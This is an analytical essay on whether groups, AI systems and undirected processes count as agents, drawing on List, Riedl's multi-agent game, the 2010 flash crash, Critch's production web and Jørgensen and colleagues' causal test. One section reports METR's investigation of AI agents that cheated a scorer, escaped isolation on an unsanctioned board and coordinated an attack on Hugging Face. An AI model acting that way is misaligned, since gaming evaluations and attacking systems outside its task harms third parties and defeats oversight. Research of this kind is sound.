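If something is a belief because of what it does, it can be in a brain, a company's files or a computer's memory. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) thinks groups and artificial systems raise similar questions because both can be goal-directed agents that aren't human and that make a difference to the social world. One question is whether people are always responsible for what such an agent does, or whether it could bear some responsibility itself. He tentatively defends the view that artificial systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be responsible moral agents. He also says that consciousness might give an artificial system a stronger moral status, but regards this as very hypothetical.

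The comparison is useful because people have long held companies to account without deciding whether companies feel anything. Its main weakness is practical, because it is much harder to find out how a trained program reached its results than how a company makes decisions. An outsider can often read a company's rules and interview its managers.

List compares groups with artificial systems, but the same reasoning covers a group made of people and machines. The delivery firm's map is the firm's belief whether a clerk or a program updates it. Replacing the clerk with a program may change the map's accuracy, but it doesn't by itself change whether the firm is an agent. That depends on whether the new arrangement still connects what the firm represents with what it does.

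### Agency from simpler parts

Some AI researchers go further and argue that connecting simple parts can create agency that none of the parts has alone. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) complain that developers focus on what individual models can do, and so underestimate the abilities and risks of systems made from them. They adapt Kenton and colleagues' definition into three conditions for what they call functional agency: a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes.

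They treat each condition as a matter of degree. A thermostat alone has no functional agency, just as it failed the earlier test. A language model, as they describe it, has learned correlations between prompts and responses and can adapt to the conversation. A self-driving car has a model of what steering and braking will do. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

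Interaction could move a system up this scale. Suppose the delivery firm's program has found only a correlation, that vans sent over the bridge tend to arrive early. This might be because the bridge is fast, or because the best drivers prefer it. If the dispatcher tosses a coin each morning to decide which vans take the bridge, and the program compares the vans' times, together they can learn what effect choosing the bridge has. Neither could do this alone, because the program can't toss the coin and the dispatcher can't keep track of hundreds of trips.

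This makes the claim plausible, but Miehling and colleagues support it with mechanisms drawn from several fields and don't demonstrate that any system has become an agent in this way. Their definition also concerns only a system's freedom to choose the means to a given goal. In their picture, a person sets the task, clarifies it and approves some of the actions. A system could therefore become much better at finding ways to reach a goal without acquiring any purpose beyond the one its user gave it.

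### Ten guessers who cannot talk

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried to measure whether a set of language models works as a whole or as a collection. The models played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The models could not communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how large the group was. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

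Players do badly in the game if they all think alike. Suppose the target is 500 and all ten players guess 60. The total is 600, which is too high. If everyone then drops to 40, the total is 400, which is too low, and the group may swing back and forth indefinitely. If only five players drop to 40, the total is 500.

Riedl ran 600 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 200 for each of three sets of instructions. The first set only explained the game. The second also gave each player a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and also told each player to think about what the others might do.

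Riedl then looked for what he calls synergy, which is information that the parts provide only in combination. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is a simple example. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, so someone who sees one switch can only guess whether the lamp is on, while someone who sees both knows. For the groups, one of his measures was:

S = I(group error now; group error next round) − Σ I(one player's guess now; group error next round)

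Here I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and the sum covers all ten players. S is positive if the group's present error reduces uncertainty about its next error by more than the sum of the reductions from each player's guess taken separately.

After correcting for bias, Riedl found that S was typically above zero under all three sets of instructions. The p-values, or the probabilities of such a result if there were no synergy, were about 10⁻¹⁶ for the plain groups, 7 × 10⁻⁷ for those with personas and 0.02 for those with the extra instruction. In a separate comparison with shuffled data, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, when about 5% would by chance alone. The evidence therefore comes from pooling the groups, not from clear individual cases.

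In the groups given the extra instruction, the guesses of three players taken together helped to predict the group's next error, but Riedl found no such effect in the other groups. Players given the instruction also differed from one another more consistently. He concludes that the wording of the instructions can turn a collection of players into an integrated, goal-directed unit.

But the groups that Riedl describes as integrated did not solve the game significantly more often than the others. Synergy was associated with success only when there was also redundancy, meaning that players' guesses carried overlapping information. Riedl tested only one game, and he warns that synergy describes how parts relate to a whole and doesn't imply sophisticated thought. The staircase lamp, for example, has synergy, but people wouldn't call it an agent.

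The experiment bears mainly on List and Pettit's requirement that a group process its attitudes and act on them, because it measures how the players' behaviour combines. It is weaker evidence on whether the group has an aim of its own, since the instructions gave every player the same aim. Riedl also changed the instructions rather than the effects of the guesses. A test closer to moving the mouse's cheese would swap the "too high" and "too low" messages partway through and check whether the group could still find the target.

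### About 1,200 agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber-security test in which each of tens of thousands of AI agents had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose staff worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model.

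Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, calls the attack an offshoot of this cheating. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

If the agents were a misused tool, it is hard to say who misused them. OpenAI set the tasks but told each agent to use only the specified flaw. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents changed how they worked to get a passing score, which a tool would not do. OpenAI may still be responsible for the damage.

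It is much easier to show that there were many agents. When one reported progress on Hugging Face, hundreds left other projects to join in, as one would expect of systems that act on the results they predict. Not all of them joined for the sake of the group. METR used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the labels in detail.

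| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

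At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined. Copies of one model can respond alike to the same news without deciding anything together, just as people in a station turn towards the same open exit, so this near-unanimity may not reflect a single decision.

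The stronger evidence for a group agent is how the agents organised their work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more resources left. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of the work to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also claimed ownership of shared resources, told others to hold off, and announced plans that anyone could veto.

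We can apply List and Pettit's conditions to this organisation. The agents kept a shared picture of the world on the board and sometimes corrected it. For example, when their environments began to reset without warning, one early explanation was a shortage of memory, but agents dropped it after others reported resets without a shortage. The agents also believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats, although METR understands that OpenAI had set up no such check. Much of what they did makes sense only given this mistaken belief. They also shared the aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

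They did less well on consistency. One agent asked the others for consent before emailing the owner of a private data set. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the attack. The group followed its veto rule, but it refused to send an email on ethical grounds while hundreds of its members broke into a company, so it did not have a coherent view of what it was willing to do. In another case, an agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. METR also found no vote or central order that committed the whole board to the attack.

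Some of the smaller teams fit the conditions better. In one, a single agent owned a shared file. When the file vanished and its owner didn't respond, a teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and replaced the file after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate for taking over. The team could tell that something was wrong, wanted to put it right and had a rule for doing so that didn't depend on any one member.

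It is less clear whether the larger organisation could survive the loss of its leaders. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The attack then wound down. This is not good evidence that the group depended on a few members, because many other agents stopped too and the attack had not produced the information that the agents wanted. On 13 July, another agent was coordinating some of the remaining agents and had introduced digital signatures so that others could check who had sent an instruction.

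One way to tell a single agent from a crowd of cooperating ones is to see what members do when the common aim conflicts with their own tasks. Several agents risked ruining their own chances by running experiments that would show the others how the scorer worked. Recruiters looked for agents with few resources left and pressed some of them to keep their promises. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, so they were giving up little. One with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early, but it too reasoned that its chances might be close to zero. The agent that had first proposed these experiments prepared one of its own, judged the risk to its task too great, and deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

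The evidence best supports calling them many agents, some of which formed small group agents for particular jobs. The case for treating all 1,200 as one agent is weaker, especially because METR's investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. The investigators warn that these readers may have exaggerated how well the agents on the board coordinated.

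## Systems that move in one direction though nobody directs them

Suppose ten firms deliver parcels in a city, and customers choose whichever promises the earliest delivery. Each firm promises slightly faster delivery to keep up with the others, and after a few years vans are speeding through every district. All ten managers may dislike this. None of them aims to speed up the city's traffic, and the firms have no common procedure for adopting such an aim, so as a group they don't meet List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent. But the competition between them isn't a tool either, because it serves no user's purpose.

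An undirected process is a pattern of interaction that pushes results in a steady direction although no person, machine or group aims at it. Such a process is neither a tool nor an agent, so those two categories don't cover every case. A council officer who knew only those categories might spend months looking for someone who wanted vans to speed, even if nobody did.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

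On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of their summary.

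The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. Prices were already falling on bad news about European debt, and the number of offers to buy E-Minis had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it held. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

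Volume is a poor guide to how many contracts people want to buy. With invented figures, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be to sell 900. If traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000 a minute, the target would rise to 4,500, even though nobody wanted to hold more contracts than before.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They normally hold no more than three or four thousand between them, so when they had about 3,300 they began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts but traded nearly 140,000, and the fund company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Then, in about 15 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded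 another 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and the price fell another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues calculate in *The Flash Crash* (2010) that the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. The program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was climbing.

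Prices of individual shares swung more widely. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a large price move, and some then stayed out of the market. The only offers left for sellers were token ones, which dealers post far from the real price because the rules require them to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

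Every participant had an ordinary purpose:

| Participant | Purpose | Effect on the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund company | To offset the risk on its shares | Its program sold faster as volume rose |
| High-frequency traders | To profit from quick trades without holding much | They resold contracts and raised the volume |
| Traders working across markets | To profit from price gaps between futures and shares | They bought E-Minis and sold shares, which spread the fall |
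| Dealers in individual shares | To avoid trading on prices that might be wrong | Many withdrew, which left few buyers |

The fund company's program was a tool, since it would have sold at the same rate however low the contracts' price fell. The traders were agents, but the crash itself was neither a tool nor an agent.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", and Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but didn't cause it. Still, one company's selling program seems to have mattered a great deal. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors bought about 50,000 contracts and sold about 80,000, of which the program sold 35,000. Without it, these investors would have sold about 45,000, fewer than they bought. This isn't proof, because some of the buyers may have bought only because the price was falling.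 According to MarketWatch, the same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

Nobody directed the crash, but it may well have depended on how one company set one program. A five-second trading halt was enough to stop the fall in the E-Mini, but the race between delivery firms would be much harder to stop.

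### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, calls such processes RAAPs in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A process is robust if it continues when somebody disturbs one of the participants, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter which participant carries out which step. His first example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and he catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised on the concept and comments as tkgilbert, says roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than particular agents do.

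The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, so they are not an undirected process. Critch's term covers both kinds of case, and his main story is a better example of the undirected kind. In it, companies buy software that advises their managers and soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones are in materials, construction and utilities. They and factories whose robots can build almost anything start to supply one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from other companies. For a while people enjoy cheap goods. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

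Critch tells the story three ways, all with the same ending. In one version the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business. Critch explains the shared ending by treating competitive pressure as a control loop that favours whatever produces faster, regardless of which jobs go first. Someone who has noticed the loop can therefore predict that machines will replace people, even without knowing in what order.

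Critch wrote all three endings himself, so their agreement illustrates his idea but isn't evidence for it. Better evidence would come from real industries where a law or a union blocked one way of automating and companies then found another.

Critch avoids calling these processes agents because he thinks the label would cause more confusion than it is worth. He accepts that the same events can also be described as the work of many agents, and he compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology. He says they suggest different remedies: the description in terms of agents suggests giving every agent a strong preference against harming people, while the description in terms of processes suggests reducing the pressure to compete.

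### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, argued in the discussion under the post that the story depends on a more familiar failure, which is that the companies' software isn't aligned with their shareholders. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he calls a system aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". If every company in the web used software that was aligned with its shareholders, the companies would still automate, trade with each other and produce as much as they could. But the shareholders would own the proceeds, and they need to breathe, so the software would put some effort into keeping the air breathable. Competition explains why the companies produce so much, but not why they would stop using what they produce to benefit their owners.

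Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, a board of directors at first meets often with its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act with fewer meetings, even if the software warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano answered that software which keeps a board happy in the short run while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment.

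By this point they disagree less about what happens in the story than about how to prevent it. Christiano would work on alignment, and Critch would have additional researchers work on how companies and countries can reach agreements. Which is better depends partly on how much a company loses by looking after people, and Christiano thinks it loses very little. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is even smaller:

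remaining share = 10,000^(0.95/0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

Critch accepted that the cost is tiny in the long run, but thought that companies with no concern for people could gain a decisive lead early on. The calculation can't settle this, because it assumes that both owners earn the same return on what they reinvest. If consulting people halved a company's growth rate, the company would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and its share would fall to 1% of what it was. Christiano's objection is strong if looking after people costs part of a company's income, but much weaker if it slows down every decision, as Gwern expects human oversight to do.

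Another commenter doubted that the race would go on to the end even so, because a few governments could force a slowdown, and honest AI advisers would warn them that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity goes extinct.

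### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding people's influence over the main systems of society. They think present trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in what AI can do or machines that are openly hostile.

The delivery firm shows how the erosion could work. Its drivers have some influence because they can strike. If the firm buys driverless vans, the drivers lose that influence, although the managers only wanted to save on wages. Customers can still take their business elsewhere, but they will matter less if most orders start to come from other automated companies. A government that draws most of its taxes from such companies will have less reason to worry about whether the former drivers can find work.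 Each of these changes makes the next a little easier, so the erosion can continue without anyone wanting the result.

Christiano's objection is weaker here. Software aligned with the firm's shareholders protects them, but it needn't protect the drivers. Many people could lose their influence even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. But anyone who claims that nearly everyone would lose it, including the owners, still has to answer Christiano's question about the shareholders.

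*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument along with a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That is a substantial assumption, because companies need customers to pay for new chips and data centres, and people who had lost their jobs would buy less. They might also riot, or vote for a ban while their votes still counted. If such disruption held up AI development, the loss of influence might stop well short of catastrophe, or society might break down suddenly instead of declining gradually. These arguments depend on an undirected process pushing steadily in one direction, so those who make them should explain why the process's own effects won't stop it. The criticism doesn't, however, show that people will keep their influence.

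### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Some people would say that these processes do have purposes. Stafford Beer, a management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), coined the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. If he was right, the ten delivery firms together have the purpose of making traffic faster, whatever their managers say. Dash (2024) defends a strong version in *Systems*, where he recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce, because "the machine is never broken".

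In 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that the maxim turns failures and side effects into purposes. A cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients would have the purpose of curing two thirds of them, and New York's buses would have the purpose of emitting carbon dioxide. His follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), whose title abbreviates the maxim, adds that purposes should help us predict what a system will do. If someone offered the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it would eventually adopt it. If the cure rate were about to reach 70% and someone proposed a way to bring it back to 66%, the hospital would fire that person.

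The 2010 crash supports Alexander. The exchanges cancelled the trades in which shares sold for a penny and, with the SEC, soon introduced new trading pauses. That is hard to explain if selling shares for a penny was one of the stock market's purposes that afternoon, as Beer's maxim implies.

The maxim's defenders are right, though, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at something else. Alexander accepts this, but thinks the maxim treats one possible explanation as the only one. Another commenter took the maxim to mean that a system can produce a result as reliably as if somebody had designed it to. That is true of the speeding vans, and it is a good reason not to blame a few reckless drivers. But the word "result" is enough to make these points. Calling the result a purpose suggests that somebody would defend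 it if the council tried to stop it, which may be false.

### Blocking the usual route

One of Alexander's commenters suggested asking whether a system would happily switch to doing the same good without the bad if it could. Alexander found this interesting but worried that the question might have no answer. For example, a charity's board, staff and donors might be glad to help the poor without paying the chief executive, but the chief executive would not be.

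We can watch what the charity does instead of asking what it would like as a whole. To find out whether a result is an aim or only a steady by-product, we can block the usual way of producing it, leave another way open, and see whether the result comes back. If New York closes a street, the buses will take another one, so transport is an aim. If the city replaces its diesel engines with electric ones, nobody at the bus company will look for another way to produce the emissions, so they were a by-product. Likewise, if the charity's board cuts the chief executive's salary and the money reappears as expenses, somebody at the charity was aiming for the chief executive to get that money, though we can't tell from the test who it was.

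This is a rougher version of Kenton and colleagues' test with the mouse and the cheese, and it has similar limits. Those involved need time to notice the block and find a way round it, and a system that finds none may have a goal but be too incompetent to reach it. The second route must also be a response to the block. When the exchange halted the E-Mini for five seconds, many individual shares kept falling, but they would probably have fallen anyway, because sellers had already triggered the falls and dealers were already withdrawing. Nothing pushed the E-Mini's price back down after the halt, so the crash fails the test, as one would expect if nobody was aiming at it.

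The race between delivery firms can pass, although nobody aims for its result either. Suppose each of the ten firms delivers 1,000 parcels a day at high speed. Whenever the officer persuades a firm to slow down, 800 of its parcels go to firms that are still fast, which buy enough vans to carry them.

| Firms that slow down | Parcels a day still delivered at high speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 9,800 |
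| 5 | 9,000 |
| 9 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 0, until a new firm opens |

Each firm that slows down is a blocked route, and most of the fast deliveries come back by another. A single company with ten depots that was determined to deliver quickly would produce much the same figures by moving parcels between depots. Critch makes a related point about the walkers: it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one of them out of it. (How a council might do this to ten rivals is a question about regulation.)

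So passing the test shows that a result will survive a local obstacle, but not that anyone is aiming at it. The officer could learn more from an obstacle that somebody can get round only at a loss. Suppose the council closes the main road, and fast delivery now requires a new sorting centre that will lose money for whoever runs it but save the others more than it loses. The company with ten depots would build the centre, because it cares about the total. None of ten rivals would build it alone, because the builder would bear the loss while the others gained. Nine of them could agree to pay the tenth to build it, but they would need a way to decide on the payments and enforce them, and would then have begun to turn into a group agent.

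## Predicting a group by treating it as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, call a group a collective agent when one can predict its joint actions by treating them as those of a single rational decision-maker with a goal. If ten delivery firms agreed to pay for a shared sorting centre, whether they counted as a collective agent would depend only on whether an outsider could predict their joint actions this way. List and Pettit would look instead at how the firms reach decisions.

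This is Dennett's intentional stance applied to a group. Jørgensen and colleagues also require the description to stay accurate when someone intervenes, as Kenton and colleagues required for single agents.

### Two models of one group

The method starts from a detailed model in which each member makes decisions separately. For the delivery firm, the members would include the dispatcher, the program, the managers and the drivers. A second, simpler model replaces them with a single decision-maker, perhaps one that wants the lowest cost per parcel. A translation between the models specifies which parts of the detailed model each part of the simple model stands for, and how to convert outcomes and interventions from one model to the other.

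To check the simple model, one makes the same intervention in both:

1. Change something in the detailed model, such as the price of diesel, and work out what every member does.
2. Convert the result into the terms of the simple model, such as the total distance the vans drive.
3. Convert the change as well, make it in the simple model, and work out what the single decision-maker does.
4. Compare the two results, which must match. Where chance plays a part, each outcome must have the same probability in both models.

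The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if the results match when nobody intervenes and under every intervention that the translation covers. The group then counts as one agent if the decision-maker in the simple model is rational, which here usually means that it achieves its goal as well as possible, given how everything else works.

Any behaviour fits the goal of valuing all outcomes equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues single out non-trivial agents, whose rule for choosing actions changes in response to at least some changes in the rest of the system. The translation can also make the test too easy. If it covered only the price of diesel, the firm might pass even though we had learned nothing about how it would react to a strike.

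### An actor and its critic

Kenton and colleagues modelled a learning program with an actor and a critic both as two agents and as one, but did not argue that treating it as one agent was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues supply that argument. Neither part has the goal of maximising reward. The critic's goal is to estimate rewards accurately, whether they are high or low, and the actor's goal is to get a high estimate from the critic, whatever the actual reward.

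Suppose the actor can go left or right, and either move can lead to a good place or a bad one. The good place gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the bad place with probability 0.2. Going left leads to the good place a quarter of the time, and going right three quarters of the time. An accurate critic will give each move its average reward:

- Left: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35
- Right: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

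The actor goes right because the critic's estimate is higher there, and a single agent that wanted only reward would do the same. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two moves, the critic's estimates also swap, and both the actor and the single agent go left. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a one-step problem like this, the two make the same choice whatever the probabilities are. The actor and critic together are therefore one agent whose goal is reward, although neither part has that goal.

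The proof compares settled states, in which the critic has already learned the new rewards. Just after the swap, the critic's estimates would be out of date and the actor would still go right. The one-part model also has no critic, so it can't represent somebody tampering with one. If a saboteur froze the estimates at 0.35 and 0.65 before the swap, the actor would go right indefinitely and earn the lower reward. An engineer worried about sabotage needs the two-part model, even though the one-part model is valid for everything it covers.

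### Members with one goal, and members with fixed rules

Members who share a goal may still not act as a single agent would. Suppose two drivers meet every day to swap parcels, and can use an old yard or a new one. Meeting at the old yard saves them an hour, meeting at the new one saves two, and going to different yards saves nothing. A single agent in charge of both vans would choose the new yard. But if the drivers are used to the old yard, neither gains by going to the new one alone, so they may never switch.

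Jørgensen and colleagues use an example with these payoffs. The detailed model has two stable results and the one-agent model has only one, so the pair fails the test. If each driver instead chose a yard assuming the other would adapt, both would choose the new one and the pair would pass. The drivers want the same things in both cases, and only how they reason about each other changes.

Another result sets out conditions under which a group can't be a non-trivial agent. Assume that the simple model is a valid abstraction, and that every change one could make in it corresponds to some change in the detailed model. Then add two conditions:

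- The translation preserves all the information on which the group's decision directly depends.
- Every part that contributes to the decision follows a fixed rule, which stays the same however the rules elsewhere in the system change.

Under these conditions, the decision-maker in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent. The group's rule is made up of its parts' rules, so if none of those can change, neither can the group's. Forty driverless vans that each follow a fixed table of instructions don't together form an agent, however clever their movements look.

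The condition about information is easy to overlook. Suppose the vans' table sends them over the bridge when the tunnel is jammed and through the tunnel when the bridge is jammed. An observer records only that one of the crossings is jammed, not which one. During roadworks in the tunnel, nine jams in ten happen there, so she sees the vans choose the bridge 90% of the time. When the roadworks move to the bridge, the figure drops to 10%. The table is the same, but the fleet seems to have adapted its rule. She would have seen that the rule hadn't changed if she had recorded which crossing was jammed.

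Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example of its kind. They suggest that such results could reassure people who set AI programs to argue against each other that the programs aren't secretly cooperating. To apply the proposition, somebody would have to decide whether a program that picks up information during the argument has changed its rule or only received a new input. MacDermott and colleagues found the same difficulty in the test for single agents. If the parts do change their rules, the proposition does not establish whether they form one agent.

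### Two countries that pollute

To try the method on a group of voters, Jørgensen and colleagues imagine countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from pollution at home, though less and less as it increases, and suffers from the world total. In the one-agent model, each country has a utility of the same kind:

U = A × q − B × q² − D × Q²

Here q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all countries. A measures the benefit, B how quickly the benefit tails off, and D the harm. The countries settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing only its own pollution. At that point, each country's pollution is:

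q = ½ × A/B − D/B × Q

Adding this up over all countries gives the total:

Q = ½ × (sum of A/B) / (1 + sum of D/B)

Suppose two countries, North and South, have A/B of 10 and 6, and D/B of 0.5 each. Total pollution is ½ × 16 / 2 = 4. North pollutes 5 − 2 = 3 and South pollutes 3 − 2 = 1. If a tax in North lowers its A/B to 8, total pollution becomes ½ × 14 / 2 = 3.5, of which North pollutes 2.25 and South 1.25.

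| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| After the tax | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| After the tax, if South's pollution were fixed | 2.33 | 1 | 3.33 |

South pollutes a little more after the tax because an extra unit of pollution does less harm when the total is lower. This happens although nobody has taxed or subsidised South's citizens. Someone who treated South's pollution as fixed would expect the total to fall by 0.67, but it falls by 0.5.

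### Three ways to vote

The simulation had 1,000 citizens in five countries, with between 99 and 412 in each. The interventions reduced citizens' gains from pollution, as a tax might, by amounts that varied from person to person. The detailed model calculated the equilibrium from the citizens' preferences and their country's voting rule. The one-agent model replaced each country's citizens with a single value of A/B and a single value of D/B.

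Jørgensen and colleagues first estimated each country's D/B by taxing only the other countries and observing how that country responded. For the random rule described below, they instead used the average of the citizens' own ratios. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of taxes to predict how each set affected the countries' A/B, and tested it on 500 new sets.

They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level of pollution that gives them the greatest total utility. Payments among the citizens give them a reason to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the level its middle citizen wants, with as many people wanting more pollution as wanting less. Under the random dictator rule, each country picks one citizen at random and follows her preferences.

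The baseline always predicted the pollution without any taxes. The errors in the table are averaged over the test cases and summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

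The citizens pursue their own goals under all three rules, and Jørgensen and colleagues drew the citizens' preferences in the same way for each. Yet five imaginary agents were a good substitute for 1,000 people under two of the rules but a poor one under the third. The difference therefore came from how the countries turned their citizens' wishes into decisions.

### What the percentages measure

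The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, the one-agent model is exactly right by construction under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting. A country that votes this way maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and that sum has the same form as each citizen's utility, with the country's A equal to the total of its citizens' benefits. The remaining error comes from the neural network. The result for median voting is better evidence because the one-agent model was not guaranteed to fit. The middle citizen before a tax may not be the middle citizen afterwards, so the country's preferences could have shifted in ways that a single A/B doesn't capture.

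Most preferences don't combine so simply. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, studied when a weighted average of people's utilities has the same form as the utilities themselves. Suppose two partners share a sum of money, and on a standard measure of dislike of risk, one scores 0.2 and the other 0.8, whatever the sum. If their utilities count equally, the couple's score is 0.5 when they share one unit of money and about 0.24 when they share a hundred. The couple still has a single goal, so it may still be an agent, but an outsider who assumed that its dislike of risk was constant, as each partner's is, would predict its choices badly. Jackson and Yariv prove that, for shared outcomes, only a narrow class of utilities avoids this problem, and that class excludes nearly all the forms economists commonly use.

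Under the random dictator rule, each country does behave like a single agent on any one occasion, because it does what the chosen citizen wants. The one-agent model predicts poorly because it has no information about who that citizen will be. If half a country's citizens would choose to pollute 2 and the other half 6, a prediction of 4 will be wrong by 2 every time, and no better prediction is available until the citizen is chosen. The baseline's error was 4.6 under this rule but only about 1.25 under the others, so most of it probably came from the random choice of citizen. The one-agent model may have done even worse than the baseline because the network had learned some of the noise in its training examples.

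A fairer test would compare average pollution over many draws, and a country with a random dictator might then look much more like one agent. But a neighbouring country planning for next year's pollution will face only one draw, so for that purpose the voting rule matters as much as the table suggests.

The baseline is a more serious weakness. It is a prediction that never changes, so any model in which taxes reduce pollution would beat it, whether or not the model included goals. In the example of North and South, each point that a tax takes off North's A/B lowers North's pollution by 0.375 and raises South's by 0.125. A statistician could fit that rule to past taxes without assuming that either country wants anything. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, such a rule would predict the effects of new taxes perfectly. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a country is better described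 as an agent than as a device, in the terms of Orseau and colleagues.

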